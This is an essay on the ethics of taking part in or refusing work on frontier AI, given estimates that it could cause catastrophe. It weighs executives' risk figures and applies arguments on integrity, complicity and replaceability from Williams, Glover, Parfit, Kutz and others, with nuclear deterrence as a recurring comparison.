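Several people who run AI companies have said how likely they think a catastrophe is. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He had earlier said 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said as much as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In the same article Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks such a disaster is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

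These people's estimates differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. Some mean the death of every human being, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for human extinction within the next ten years. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which would be less than half as long. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also meant the next ten years when he gave a figure of one in three in October 2026, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*.

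Combining the bottom of Amodei's earlier range with Hubinger's period gives a 10 per cent risk over ten years. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that is 830 million expected deaths. For comparison, the United States had 234 million inhabitants in 1985. If drivers killed 20,000 other people that year, each inhabitant's chance of dying that way was about 1 in 12,000 a year, or 1 in 1,200 over ten years at the same rate. A 10 per cent risk is more than a hundred times as large.

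The estimate would therefore have to be about a hundred times too high before the risk to each person from AI fell to that of road accidents, which Americans have long tolerated. Even then, the risk from AI would be worse in one way, because it includes human extinction. A critic of AI development doesn't need to defend exactly 10 per cent, since even 1 per cent would be far more than we let strangers impose on us for their own profit.

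The sum cannot show that the danger is real. The probability in it is a guess, because no superintelligence has ever existed and nobody can count how often one kills people, the way an insurer can count car crashes. Multiplying that guess by the world's population gives a very large number that is no more reliable than the guess. Axios also reports a figure of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which the same multiplication would turn into nearly 8.3 billion deaths.

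By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted to give a single figure. He told CNN that it made the future sound like "a roll of the dice", and that the chance of disaster was very low on the right path and perhaps higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one. Governments and companies can change the odds, but everyone else is still exposed to the risk and wants to know which path they will take. Lackey faced a similar difficulty over nuclear war, and thought it better to argue at length that other people's estimates were false than to say that nobody knows the probabilities. A developer that finds 10 per cent misleading could give its own estimate for the path the industry is taking.

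A person's estimate of a risk can affect how we judge them, even if the estimate is poor. In *Risky Killing*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse, other things being equal, the more likely the killer sincerely and sanely believed that outcome to be, because knowingly taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows them greater disrespect. On this view, if an AI system killed people, a developer who had privately expected a 25 per cent chance of it would have wronged them more seriously than one who had sincerely thought it almost impossible. Lazar's argument concerns killings that happen, so it is less useful for judging a risk that ends up killing no one.

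A developer who avoids thinking about the danger may still be negligent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which deals with more ordinary harms from AI, calls a driver negligent if he has never had his brakes checked, and says that developers likewise have a duty to test their systems extensively before deployment. Once a system's record is known, a developer still has to decide how much risk is reckless, and for superintelligence the developer would have to decide that without a record.

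### When a developer adds some risk to reduce the total

Amodei also told CNN that if "we go too slow", the wrong people will control the technology and the chance of disaster will become very high, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026). Suppose, as in an earlier example with invented figures, that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone if a careful company stays out of the race and a 22 per cent chance if the company stays in. The company's own system accounts for 4 of those 22 points, and its rivals' systems for the other 18. By staying in, the company takes on a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone itself, and cuts the chance that a rival does so by 12 points, from 30 to 18 per cent.

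A consequentialist would tell the company to stay, because staying saves 664 million lives on average (0.08 × 8.3 billion). Someone who thinks nobody may knowingly take a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone would tell it to leave. Lackey says people who believe in moral constraints must see a moral difference between killing and failing to save, but needn't treat it as infinite. With these figures, a person would want the company to leave only if she thought a death it caused was more than three times as bad as a death it failed to prevent.

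Deterrence usually moves danger from some people to others. In his review of Kenny, Lackey imagines a nation that can cut the chance of a nuclear attack on itself from 90 to 10 per cent by building a machine that is sure to retaliate. He says many people would think this permissible. But civilians in the enemy country, who were in no danger from that nation before, would then face a 10 per cent chance of destruction. The careful AI company moves no danger onto anyone by staying, because everyone, including people who hate the company, has a 30 per cent chance of being killed if it leaves and a 22 per cent chance if it stays. If they believed the figures and had only those two options, they would all have good reason to ask it to stay. It would be perverse to forbid the company to stay for the sake of people who hadn't consented.

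This is the best answer a developer can give to Lackey's argument, but it assumes that others are to blame for the 30 per cent. Kavka thinks that a man trapped in a room with a stick of dynamite may throw it out of the window if that is his only escape, even though it might injure people passing by. We would think less well of him if he had helped to light the fuse. A company that has pushed its rivals to go faster is partly responsible for the danger it says it is reducing. Lackey also dismisses the idea that the United States made the world safer by never launching a preventive nuclear war, because a driver earns no special credit for staying sober. Similarly, a company cannot claim credit just for being less careless than it might have been. It has to make the total danger smaller than it would be without the company.

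If the careful company made its rivals hurry so much that the total risk rose above 30 per cent, it would be risking everyone's life and making everyone less safe, and Lackey's argument would condemn it. An argument from risk cannot require a developer to stop regardless of what others do, as Grisez's ban on murder can, but it can require the developer to stop unless it has good evidence that continuing makes everyone safer. The people in danger have good reason to want someone other than the developer to judge that evidence.

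## Whether concern for one's own part is self-indulgent

Suppose a researcher believes that everyone would be slightly safer if she stayed at a careful AI company, but she leaves because she can't bear to contribute to the danger. Under the clean-hands objection, her choice seems selfish because it appears to put her peace of mind before other people's lives. In the 1970s the British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known defence of such refusals, but he did not think his defence settled what a country should do about nuclear weapons.

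### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that judges acts by how they affect people's welfare. He wrote that people who put rules first must answer a charge of "heartlessness", because they seem to care more about obeying a rule than about preventing avoidable suffering. Williams replied with two invented cases.

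George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes that kind of warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George declines, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. That is partly why the older man wants George to have the job. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

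Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers to discourage protest. The captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

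A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would think both answers obvious. Williams thought the answer about George was wrong. He thought the answer about Jim was probably right but not obvious, and that nobody could tell whether it was right just by comparing the results of each choice.

Consequentialists hold a person as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a view Williams called negative responsibility. He agreed that if Jim refused, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him, "You could have prevented it". But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative. The soldiers' own plans force the choice on Jim.

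Williams's deeper complaint was about what happens to a person who must always choose whatever has the best results overall. People have commitments, by which he meant projects they take so seriously that their lives are about them, and George's opposition to chemical weapons could be one. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George would get from keeping to it as one small item among everybody's satisfactions. If a zealous rival applies for the job, the total changes, and George has to help make the weapons despite his conviction. Williams thought it absurd to demand this of someone who has built his life around that conviction. George would become a channel for other people's plans, and his actions would no longer come from what he believes. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense". His objection doesn't depend on George being miserable, since a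 utilitarian can add that misery to the total, though one man's misery will seldom change it.

Williams said that these considerations do not by themselves solve such dilemmas. He denied that George ought to take the job, but he didn't say whether George would do wrong if he took it for his children's sake, or how much worse the rival would have to be to change the answer. If the rival were likely to develop a weapon that killed a million people, George's position would be much more like Jim's. Williams asked whether it matters that the people Jim could save are in front of him, while those George's work might endanger are hypothetical or far away. This may explain why the two cases feel different, but a death from nerve gas in ten years' time matters as much as a villager's death now. Most people who work on nuclear weapons or frontier AI are more like George than Jim, because the people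 at risk are far away and may never be harmed.

Someone might call Jim's reluctance to shoot self-indulgent squeamishness when nineteen lives are at stake. Williams admitted that this charge is powerful, but he thought it proves less than it seems to. It treats Jim's horror as only an unpleasant feeling, and avoiding an unpleasant feeling would not justify letting nineteen people die. But Jim's horror expresses his belief that it would be wrong to shoot an innocent man. He may be mistaken, and he ought to think hard about whether he is. Calling him squeamish does not help him decide, because it assumes that he is mistaken.

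### Acting on a commitment and admiring oneself for it

Williams (1976), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, asks what would make the charge of self-indulgence true. He assumes that refusing will have worse results than complying. Some opponents of utilitarianism avoid this assumption by saying that nobody can trust hijackers to keep their word, so giving in may save no one. Williams calls this "a cop-out", because some threats are perfectly reliable.

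A refusal that has worse results is not always self-indulgent. If a man gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty, in a project that does more harm than good, we might call him rash but not self-indulgent. Utilitarians can also be self-indulgent. Williams imagines a man who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him. If he doesn't seem to care much about the people who will benefit, we may suspect that he mainly cares about seeing himself as a caring person.

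Williams concludes that self-indulgence means thinking about one's own virtue when one should be thinking about what other people need. A woman who lends a neighbour money for rent is self-indulgent if she is mostly enjoying her own generosity, even though the neighbour gets the same money. Williams draws a similar contrast outside morality, between a man who acts out of love for Isolde and one who acts to see himself as a great Tristan.

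Williams argues that integrity isn't a motive, and so isn't a self-indulgent one, even though it may seem to be entirely about oneself. A person with integrity acts from what he cares about most deeply, and has the courage and self-control to do so. George shows integrity if he turns down the job because he thinks nobody should make nerve gas, but he would be thinking about himself if he turned it down in order to have integrity.

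Refusers often say that even if others do evil, it will not happen through them. Williams thinks we cannot infer their motive from this. One person may say it out of fear of contamination, which can be a kind of cowardice. Another may be refusing to let other people's threats push him into something he already has good reasons not to do. Jacob Coxon's wish to have no further part in Anthropic's work could have had either motive. His complaint that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives is better evidence of his motive, because it is about other people.

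Some utilitarians admire people with strong principles but want them to drop a principle whenever breaking it would have better results. Williams thinks this is psychologically impossible, because nobody can be truly repelled by killing and also stop being repelled whenever killing would have better results. So anyone who wants the world to contain such people must accept that they will sometimes do what a utilitarian considers wrong. A utilitarian can answer that it is good to have such people, even though they sometimes act wrongly. This answer is more convincing about governments and boards of directors than about Jim, because they can take months over a decision and check whether their revulsion is a good guide.

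### Concern for the people who would be harmed

Williams shows that a refuser need not be thinking about himself, but he says less about why killing one person might be worse than letting someone else kill several. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel offered an explanation in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). In his example, a driver has crashed on a deserted road, and his passengers are badly hurt. He finds a house with a car in the garage, but the old woman who lives there gets frightened and locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside. If he twisted the child's arm, the woman would probably tell him where the car keys are.

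Most people would hesitate to twist the child's arm, although a sore arm is a small harm compared with the passengers' injuries. Nagel thinks they hesitate because a person who aims at harm must adjust his actions to bring it about. If the child didn't cry loudly enough, the driver would have to twist harder. But if he only foresaw that his shouting would frighten the child, he would be glad if it didn't.

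This explanation fits a nuclear deterrent that depends on civilian deaths, but it fits George less well. His employers would pay him to make weapons deadlier, but the older chemist wants him there to slow the work down. If George took the job for that reason, he would be pleased whenever an experiment failed.

In an earlier essay, "War and Massacre" (1972), Nagel rejected the idea that a good person should sacrifice his moral integrity when the end is important enough. By integrity he meant moral uprightness, not faithfulness to one's own commitments. He argued that if doing something terrible were right, the person who did it would keep his integrity. This implies that a wish to stay upright can't be what makes an act wrong. The act must be wrong for some other reason, such as what it does to the victim.

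John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez answered the clean-hands charge similarly. They held that a person who refuses to threaten cities is concerned about the people who live in them, not about his own record. They also argued that intending to kill gives a person a murderer's character. That point sounds more self-regarding, but it is consistent with their reply, since the character is bad because of what such a person is willing to do to others.

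The reply works less well for Jim. The man he would shoot will die anyway, and the villagers are begging Jim to shoot, so it is hard to say that he would be refusing for that man's sake. The people of a target city, by contrast, have not asked anyone to threaten them, and most of them would live if neither side fired.

In "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Hill argued that someone may reasonably want to dissociate herself from an injustice even if she has no hope of stopping it or helping its victims. Suppose a woman belongs to a golf club that excludes Jews. If she resigns, the club will replace her and keep excluding Jews. But she will no longer be part of the group excluding them, and she will have taken their side. She can resign without believing that she is a better person than the other members.

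Her resignation is easy to defend because it does little harm to anyone. Hill's "Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil" (1983) discusses the harder case of people who refuse to do a lesser evil that would prevent a greater one. A safety researcher deciding whether to resign has a similar problem if she thinks her work is wrong but it is in fact reducing the danger. She can't decide by taking the victims' side, because she may be helping to endanger the same people she is trying to protect.

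### What integrity cannot justify

Critics point out that a person can have integrity in the service of a terrible cause. In his half of the book with Smart, Williams includes "one's own genius" and "the pursuit of danger" among the things people commit themselves to. The rival chemist may have built his life around biological weapons just as George has built his around opposing them. If integrity were enough to justify a refusal, it would also justify a clerk whose deepest convictions lead him to refuse to register a marriage between a black woman and a white man.

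Williams didn't claim that integrity was enough. He wanted to show that utilitarians can't make sense of something most of us value. To defend George but not the clerk, a supporter of refusal needs an independent reason to think that George's conviction is right. The refusal argument's reason is its ban on deliberately killing the people of cities. Integrity can still be a reason to let people avoid work they find abhorrent, even if they are mistaken about it. Many countries with conscription have excused conscientious objectors without agreeing with them.

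Another criticism is that a victim gains nothing from the refuser's reasons. Williams more or less conceded this when he wrote that the villagers "quite properly, have no interest" in Jim's integrity. If the rival's weapon kills a family, it makes no difference to them whether George turned down the job out of conviction or vanity. But if Jim shot a man to save the others, his good motives wouldn't help that man either. The criticism shows that motives can't compensate anyone for being killed, but a critic who believes that only the number of deaths matters needs a separate argument for consequentialism. Still, a refuser who told the people who suffered only that she was being true to herself would be giving them a very poor answer. She would have to explain why what she refused to do was wrong.

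### Williams on nuclear weapons

Williams agreed with much of the unilateralists' argument and, like them, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. But he did not think the moral argument was the reason to do it.

In November 1982 Williams gave a talk on Channel 4 about what he called the Simple Moral Argument, presumably the argument that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. According to the Dominican priest Roger Ruston, in *Reasoning about the Bomb*, Williams said the argument worked in the abstract but was useless for deciding how to live with nuclear weapons now that they exist. He thought that decision called for practical and political reasoning, but added that such reasoning unfortunately soon breaks down in the complexities of deterrence theory and leaves us with only scepticism.

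Ruston objected that the Christian rules for a just war were never meant to be abstract, and that nobody can apply them without knowing what the weapons do, what governments plan to hit, and how an arms race develops. He thought these facts showed deterrence to be both irrational and immoral, since it relies on a willingness to destroy whole nations, which no human purpose could justify. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks morality has nothing more to add once the practical questions begin. Ruston's position was less strict than Grisez's. He accepted that a deterrent would be a tolerable paradox if it could resist accidents, arms races and plans for fighting a nuclear war, though he was sure none could.

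Williams returned to the subject in "Morality, Scepticism and the Nuclear Arms Race", his contribution to the 1984 collection *Objections to Nuclear Defence*. Keith Kyle, who reviewed it for the London Review of Books, reports that Williams agreed with Anthony Kenny that deterrence requires a real conditional intention to use the weapons. But Williams doubted that possessing them "is in itself a moral issue". Nobody can disinvent the bomb, and if every country disarmed, each would suspect the others of hiding a few weapons or preparing to build more. He thought the world would probably be better off with two sides keeping a nuclear balance at some level.

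He still wanted Britain to give up its weapons and Nato its cruise and Pershing II missiles, but he gave simplicity as his reason. He complained that nuclear strategists dealt in absurdly complex scenarios, which always favoured more weapons. Kenny and Michael Dummett, another Oxford philosopher in the collection, agreed with him about the intention but concluded that the only proper course was to disarm unilaterally. Dummett also wanted Britain to remove the American bases and leave Nato.

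Williams's position on the bomb is harder to defend than his position on George. If retaliation would be mass murder, and deterrence requires people who really intend it, then keeping a deterrent raises a moral question even if abolishing it would be dangerous. Perhaps he meant only that possessing warheads, as distinct from threatening cities with them, is not a moral issue. Or he may have thought that the danger of a disarmed world outweighed the wrong, which would be a threshold view.

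### Whether a state or a company can have integrity

Williams deliberately left politics out of his essay on self-indulgence. He thought a politician's dilemmas were not just larger versions of George's. His reasons were that citizens trust their leaders to get results that may require distasteful acts, and that moral expectations are weaker in international relations than in ordinary life. George's moral judgement should decide whether he takes the job, but it is much less clear how far a prime minister's should decide whether Britain keeps Trident.

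Integrity in Williams's sense requires caring deeply about something and living accordingly. A state can keep its promises and obey its constitution, but it has no life to build around a cause. The convictions belong to its ministers, sailors and voters, who disagree with one another. When Labour dropped unilateralism in 1989, some party members may have felt they had betrayed themselves, but Britain had not betrayed any commitment of its own.

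Even in a company, whose founders can choose a purpose and recruit people who share it, integrity seems to belong to the people rather than the institution. Suppose a Quaker printing firm has refused military work for a century. If its owners accepted an army contract to save the business, the staff might well say that the firm had lost its integrity. But if every Quaker had left years earlier and only the rule remained, the owners could drop it without anyone giving up a commitment. The integrity had belonged to the Quakers, and the rule had helped them act on it. Anthropic's old pledge to pause also helped its staff hold to a commitment, but the company could remove it by rewriting a document. An employee who had joined because of the pledge might then have felt that she could not stay without losing her integrity.

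Integrity gives a prime minister who has opposed nuclear weapons all her life a reason not to write an order to retaliate, and perhaps not to take the job. She can't offer the same reason for disarming a country in which many people don't share her commitment. For that, she would need to argue that it is wrong for anyone to keep the deterrent. Complicity differs from integrity because the members of a state or company can share responsibility for its wrongdoing even if the state or company has no convictions of its own.

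### A test of the refuser's motive

Williams treats what a refuser gives up as some evidence that he isn't self-indulgent, though a person can give up a great deal while admiring himself. A stricter test is to imagine that refusing brings no admiration. Suppose George turns down the job, and the older chemist tells everyone that the laboratory rejected him as incompetent. His friends believe it, his children go without things they need, and he can never correct the story. If he would still refuse, he isn't doing it for his reputation. He might still enjoy thinking of himself as a martyr, so suppose also that he will forget the episode within a week. If he would refuse even then, it is hard to see how self-admiration could be his motive.

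We can also ask how George would feel once the rival had started work. He would be satisfied if he wanted only a clean record, but if he cared about the people the weapons might kill, he would still be worried and would probably look for another way to help them.

A person can refuse publicly and still pass this test, since a protest is no use if nobody hears of it. Coxon resigned publicly, but he had decided to leave before he thought of any use for the publicity, which suggests he would have left even without an audience. His promise to give away the value of his OpenAI shares is weaker evidence, because he made it only after people ridiculed him.

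People who stay should ask themselves the same questions. An engineer at a frontier company may enjoy thinking of herself as more responsible than her colleagues, much as Williams's utilitarian enjoys thinking of himself as a friend of humanity. She could ask whether she would keep the job if her shares were worthless and everyone she respected thought she was there for the money.

Someone can pass the test and still make the wrong choice. Jim might refuse without thinking of his own virtue, and accept that the villagers' families will hate him for the rest of his life, but he might still be wrong to let nineteen people die.

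## Whether it matters that someone else will do it

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind systems such as ChatGPT. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work, because he could not see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI. According to Fortune (2023), he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was then leaving Google, though not to end his part in the work. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely.

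The excuse relies on replaceability, the claim that if you refuse, someone else will do the same thing. This may well be true of Hinton, since other people were studying neural networks too. If someone else would have done the same work just as soon, he had no reason to think that refusing would have made the world better. In that case, if he still had something to regret, it must have been his own part in the work.

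### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Like George in Bernard Williams's example, Glover's scientist has the chance of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer, or torturing prisoners for the police of apartheid South Africa, because somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Few of us would accept the excuse from the torturer, but Glover thought it very hard to refute if we judge acts only by their results.

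Glover replies that the scientist has probably overlooked some effects of refusing. If he refuses, he can look for useful research to do instead, whereas the person who takes the weapons job might not otherwise have done anything useful. Refusing on principle may also make such work slightly less respectable among scientists who know him, and he can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to do it slowly and badly. That scientist would have to lie to his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the lying out of the rest of his life.

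These side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. People would have noticed if Bertrand Russell had refused such a job, but hardly anyone would notice if this man did. If the side effects are too small to matter, Glover thinks we should accept the excuse that someone else will do it.

Some people would answer by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this test, partly because of what it could imply about disarmament. A state that ignores how other states will really behave might conclude that it should disarm, because the world would be better if every state did. If no others do, it may be destroyed. Glover calls such conduct noble, but says a state acting this way has stopped judging by consequences.

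### "But not through me"

In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that the simple step for a brave man is to take no part in the lie. The lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle. Someone who follows it can agree that chemical weapons are bad because of their consequences, and still refuse to be the person who brings those consequences about.

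Glover objects that a person who follows the principle when taking the job would have better side effects keeps his hands clean but leaves other people worse off. He also thinks the principle depends on a doubtful distinction between acts and omissions. It implies that Williams's Jim would do something much worse if he shot a villager than if he refused, knowing that a soldier would then shoot the same villager. Glover suspects that we accept the principle partly because we admire people like Solzhenitsyn, although we can admire a person's courage and still think he made the wrong choice.

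Glover illustrates the danger with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and her one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel holds out the onion to pull her to heaven. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is hers, and the onion breaks. The story is a fair criticism of people who treat their virtue as a possession, but not of a refuser who is thinking about the people the weapons would kill. Glover partly allows for this. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine quality that had too strong a hold on him. He applies the onion story only to a Jim who explains that he has read Williams and is preserving his integrity.

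Glover concludes, half jokingly, that when the excuse is sound, it may be better not to say so in print. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College class notes on the essay, explains the serious worry behind this, which is that people who accepted the excuse in principle would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Someone whose salary and shares depend on frontier AI has an obvious motive to do this.

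### Harm that people do together

Some people who think they make no difference make a small one. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which adds up to one whole lunch.

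The British philosopher Derek Parfit developed this into a case about torture. In the New Statesman's retelling, a thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on one victim each. Now each presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of all thousand victims. No single press makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but the victims suffer as much as before. By the same reasoning, an engineer cannot dismiss her contribution to a dangerous AI model on the grounds that it brought the release forward by only an hour.

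Tiny chances matter in a similar way. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that a nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million.

If someone else would do exactly the same harm in your place, though, all of it would happen anyway. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Given the other's shot, neither man's shot makes the outcome worse. Yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit's explanation in 1984 was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

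He later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) argues that we can explain what is wrong by looking at each man separately. If neither knew about the other, each was trying to commit murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each had made it more likely that the other would. But if there was no agreement, and each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit thought whether they deserve blame depends on why they fired.

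A researcher who is certain that someone just as good will replace her is in much the same position as the last pair of gunmen. If Parfit's later view is right, the harm her project may do gives her no reason to refuse, though her motives may still deserve criticism. But she is very unlikely to be certain. Parfit thought that a consequentialist ought to refuse if refusing does no harm and there is the slightest chance that enough other people will refuse too.

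### Taking part without making a difference

The American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable for a shared wrong even when they make no difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 crewmen flew in 1,000 planes, and they probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. The same number would have died if only 999 planes had flown, so every crew could truthfully say that it had changed nothing. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, replies that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. On this view, each crewman is accountable because he meant to do his part in bombing the city.

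Kutz's principle fits a submarine crew well, because they mean to do their part in threatening cities, but it fits an AI researcher less easily, because nobody on her project means to kill anyone. It applies to her only if building the model is wrong for some other reason, such as the risk it imposes on everyone. If a careful company makes everyone safer by continuing to build frontier AI, her work may not make her complicit in any wrong.

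The British legal philosopher John Gardner thought Kutz was too quick to reject the idea that an accomplice must make a difference. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else will sell the guns if he doesn't. Gardner answers that the dealer has added his own sales to the wrongs in the world, and that he has to justify them because they are his. He may have prevented a rival from making the same sales, but he can use that as a justification only if it was his reason for selling, and most arms dealers sell guns to make money.

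By this standard Hinton's excuse fails, since he did not study neural networks to stop somebody else from studying them. His better defence is that he was trying to understand how the brain learns, and the technology was a side effect. An engineer who joins Anthropic for the salary could not defend herself with Dario Amodei's argument about less careful rivals, even if the argument is correct. But if she made the model safer, the people at risk would still be glad she was there. Gardner has explained how she can defend taking the job, which is a separate question from whether she should take it.

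Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make someone complicit, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act itself. How much blame she deserves depends on four things:

- how bad the wrong is
- how far she is responsible for having contributed
- how much she contributed
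- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Replaceability matters to the third of these, how essential the contribution was. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that the two judge this by imagining what would have happened without the contribution. So a welder whom the shipyard could replace in a day contributes less than a designer it couldn't replace, but he still contributes. The other factors can matter more. In *What is complicity?*, a researcher who improves facial recognition contributes to the harm that others later do with it, without having joined them. But consultants who install a system so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are full partners in the wrong, even if the regime could easily have hired another firm.

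### An example of a replaceable researcher

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. A researcher who would have done 1 per cent of the work turns the job down, and the company hires a man 90 per cent as able. The search for him and his slower work delay the project by two weeks. She does safety research at a university instead. Each week of delay lowers the danger by 0.01 percentage points by giving other people longer to prepare, and her safety research lowers it by another 0.01 points.

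If only the difference she makes matters, she should refuse. Her refusal lowers the danger by 0.03 percentage points, which saves about 2.5 million lives on average (0.0003 × 8.3 billion). A third of this comes from her safety research. Her refusal prevents fewer than the 8.3 million expected deaths that would be her 1 per cent share if the danger were divided among the staff, because her replacement will do most of the same work.

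Parfit's rescue case shows why it is a mistake to judge what someone does by their share of the good a group achieves. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people on his own. He would be wrong to stay for his share of the hundred lives, since the other four will save the miners without him. In the same way, a safety researcher at a frontier company should consider moving if somebody just as good would replace her and nobody else would do the work she could do elsewhere.

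Small changes to the example can reverse the answer. If her replacement is also less careful, and this adds 0.05 points to the danger, her refusal raises the danger by 0.02 points overall and causes about 1.7 million more deaths on average. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, the two-week delay may achieve nothing, which would leave her safety research as the only reason to refuse.

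On Kutz's principle, none of this affects whether she would be accountable. If the project is wrong and she joins it, she shares responsibility for it, even if the company could have hired someone equally able. But she can be accountable for taking part without being forbidden to do so. In the case of the careless replacement, someone who accepts Kutz's principle could tell her to join, prevent what harm she can, and accept her share of the blame, much as Michael Walzer wanted his politician to accept that he was guilty. Telling her to refuse, when refusing would add 1.7 million expected deaths, would require a very strong moral constraint against taking part.

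Lepora and Goodin would presumably count the size of the possible disaster heavily against her, as well as her knowledge of it. They would blame her less because the company could replace her with someone nearly as good and because she doesn't want anyone to die.

### When replacement fails

If a company replaces a researcher who refuses by hiring from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, which it may fill by hiring from a third company. The chain ends when someone enters the field who would otherwise have stayed out, or when a company leaves a post empty. A refusal that barely affects one company may therefore still leave the industry with one researcher fewer. The chain could also end badly, if a company fills the last vacancy with someone who was doing safety research at a university.

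Frontier companies pay researchers very high salaries, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on companies competing for recruits. This suggests that good researchers are hard to replace, but pay is weaker evidence of that than it looks. When a project costs billions of dollars, a company can justify paying a great deal for someone only 10 per cent better than the next candidate. And a company that is eager to hire a leading scientist might not miss an ordinary engineer. As AI does more of the work of building new models, it may also be able to do part of a missing engineer's work, although the few people who can direct it well might become harder to replace.

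If a researcher quits, the company may be able to hire someone who can write the same code. But she may be hard to replace as a witness, because the new hire can't tell the public why she left. This is one of the side effects Glover had in mind.

People who refuse are also much harder to replace when many refuse at once. The frontier companies could probably have replaced any one of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, but they could hardly have replaced more than 1,300 of them in the same month. In 1984 Parfit said that a person who has done the best she can alone should ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better, and whether she could persuade its members to do so.

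She can also count the chance that her own refusal will be decisive. Suppose a company can cope if 99 researchers leave, but losing one more would stop its project for a year. If the number of other people who leave is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 199, the chance that she is the hundredth to leave is 1 in 200, so on average her leaving delays the project by nearly two days (365 ÷ 200). This assumes that a mass walkout is quite likely. If she expects only five colleagues to leave, the chance is close to zero. That chance may grow, though, because each departure can make the next one easier. Glover calls this kind of effect a spiral, and thinks people often underestimate it.

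### Whether a rival's persistence changes the duty to refuse

"Someone else will do it" can mean that someone will do it instead of you, or that someone will do it too. You are replaceable only in the first case. If a welder leaves the submarine yard, another welder finishes the hull. But if Britain scraps Trident, no other country takes over its submarines, and Russia already has its own missiles. Those missiles may make British disarmament dangerous, but they do not mean that Britain's refusal would change nothing. The nearest replacement for Trident would be the American deterrent, if Britain stayed in Nato and relied on it.

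AI companies face both kinds of rival. Suppose a company's model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a rival's has a separate 30 per cent chance. If both build, the danger is 37 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). If the company stops and the rival continues as before, the danger falls to 30 per cent. Stopping therefore removes 7 points of danger, compared with 10 if there were no rival. It is useless or harmful only if the rival responds by building more, or faster, than it otherwise would have.

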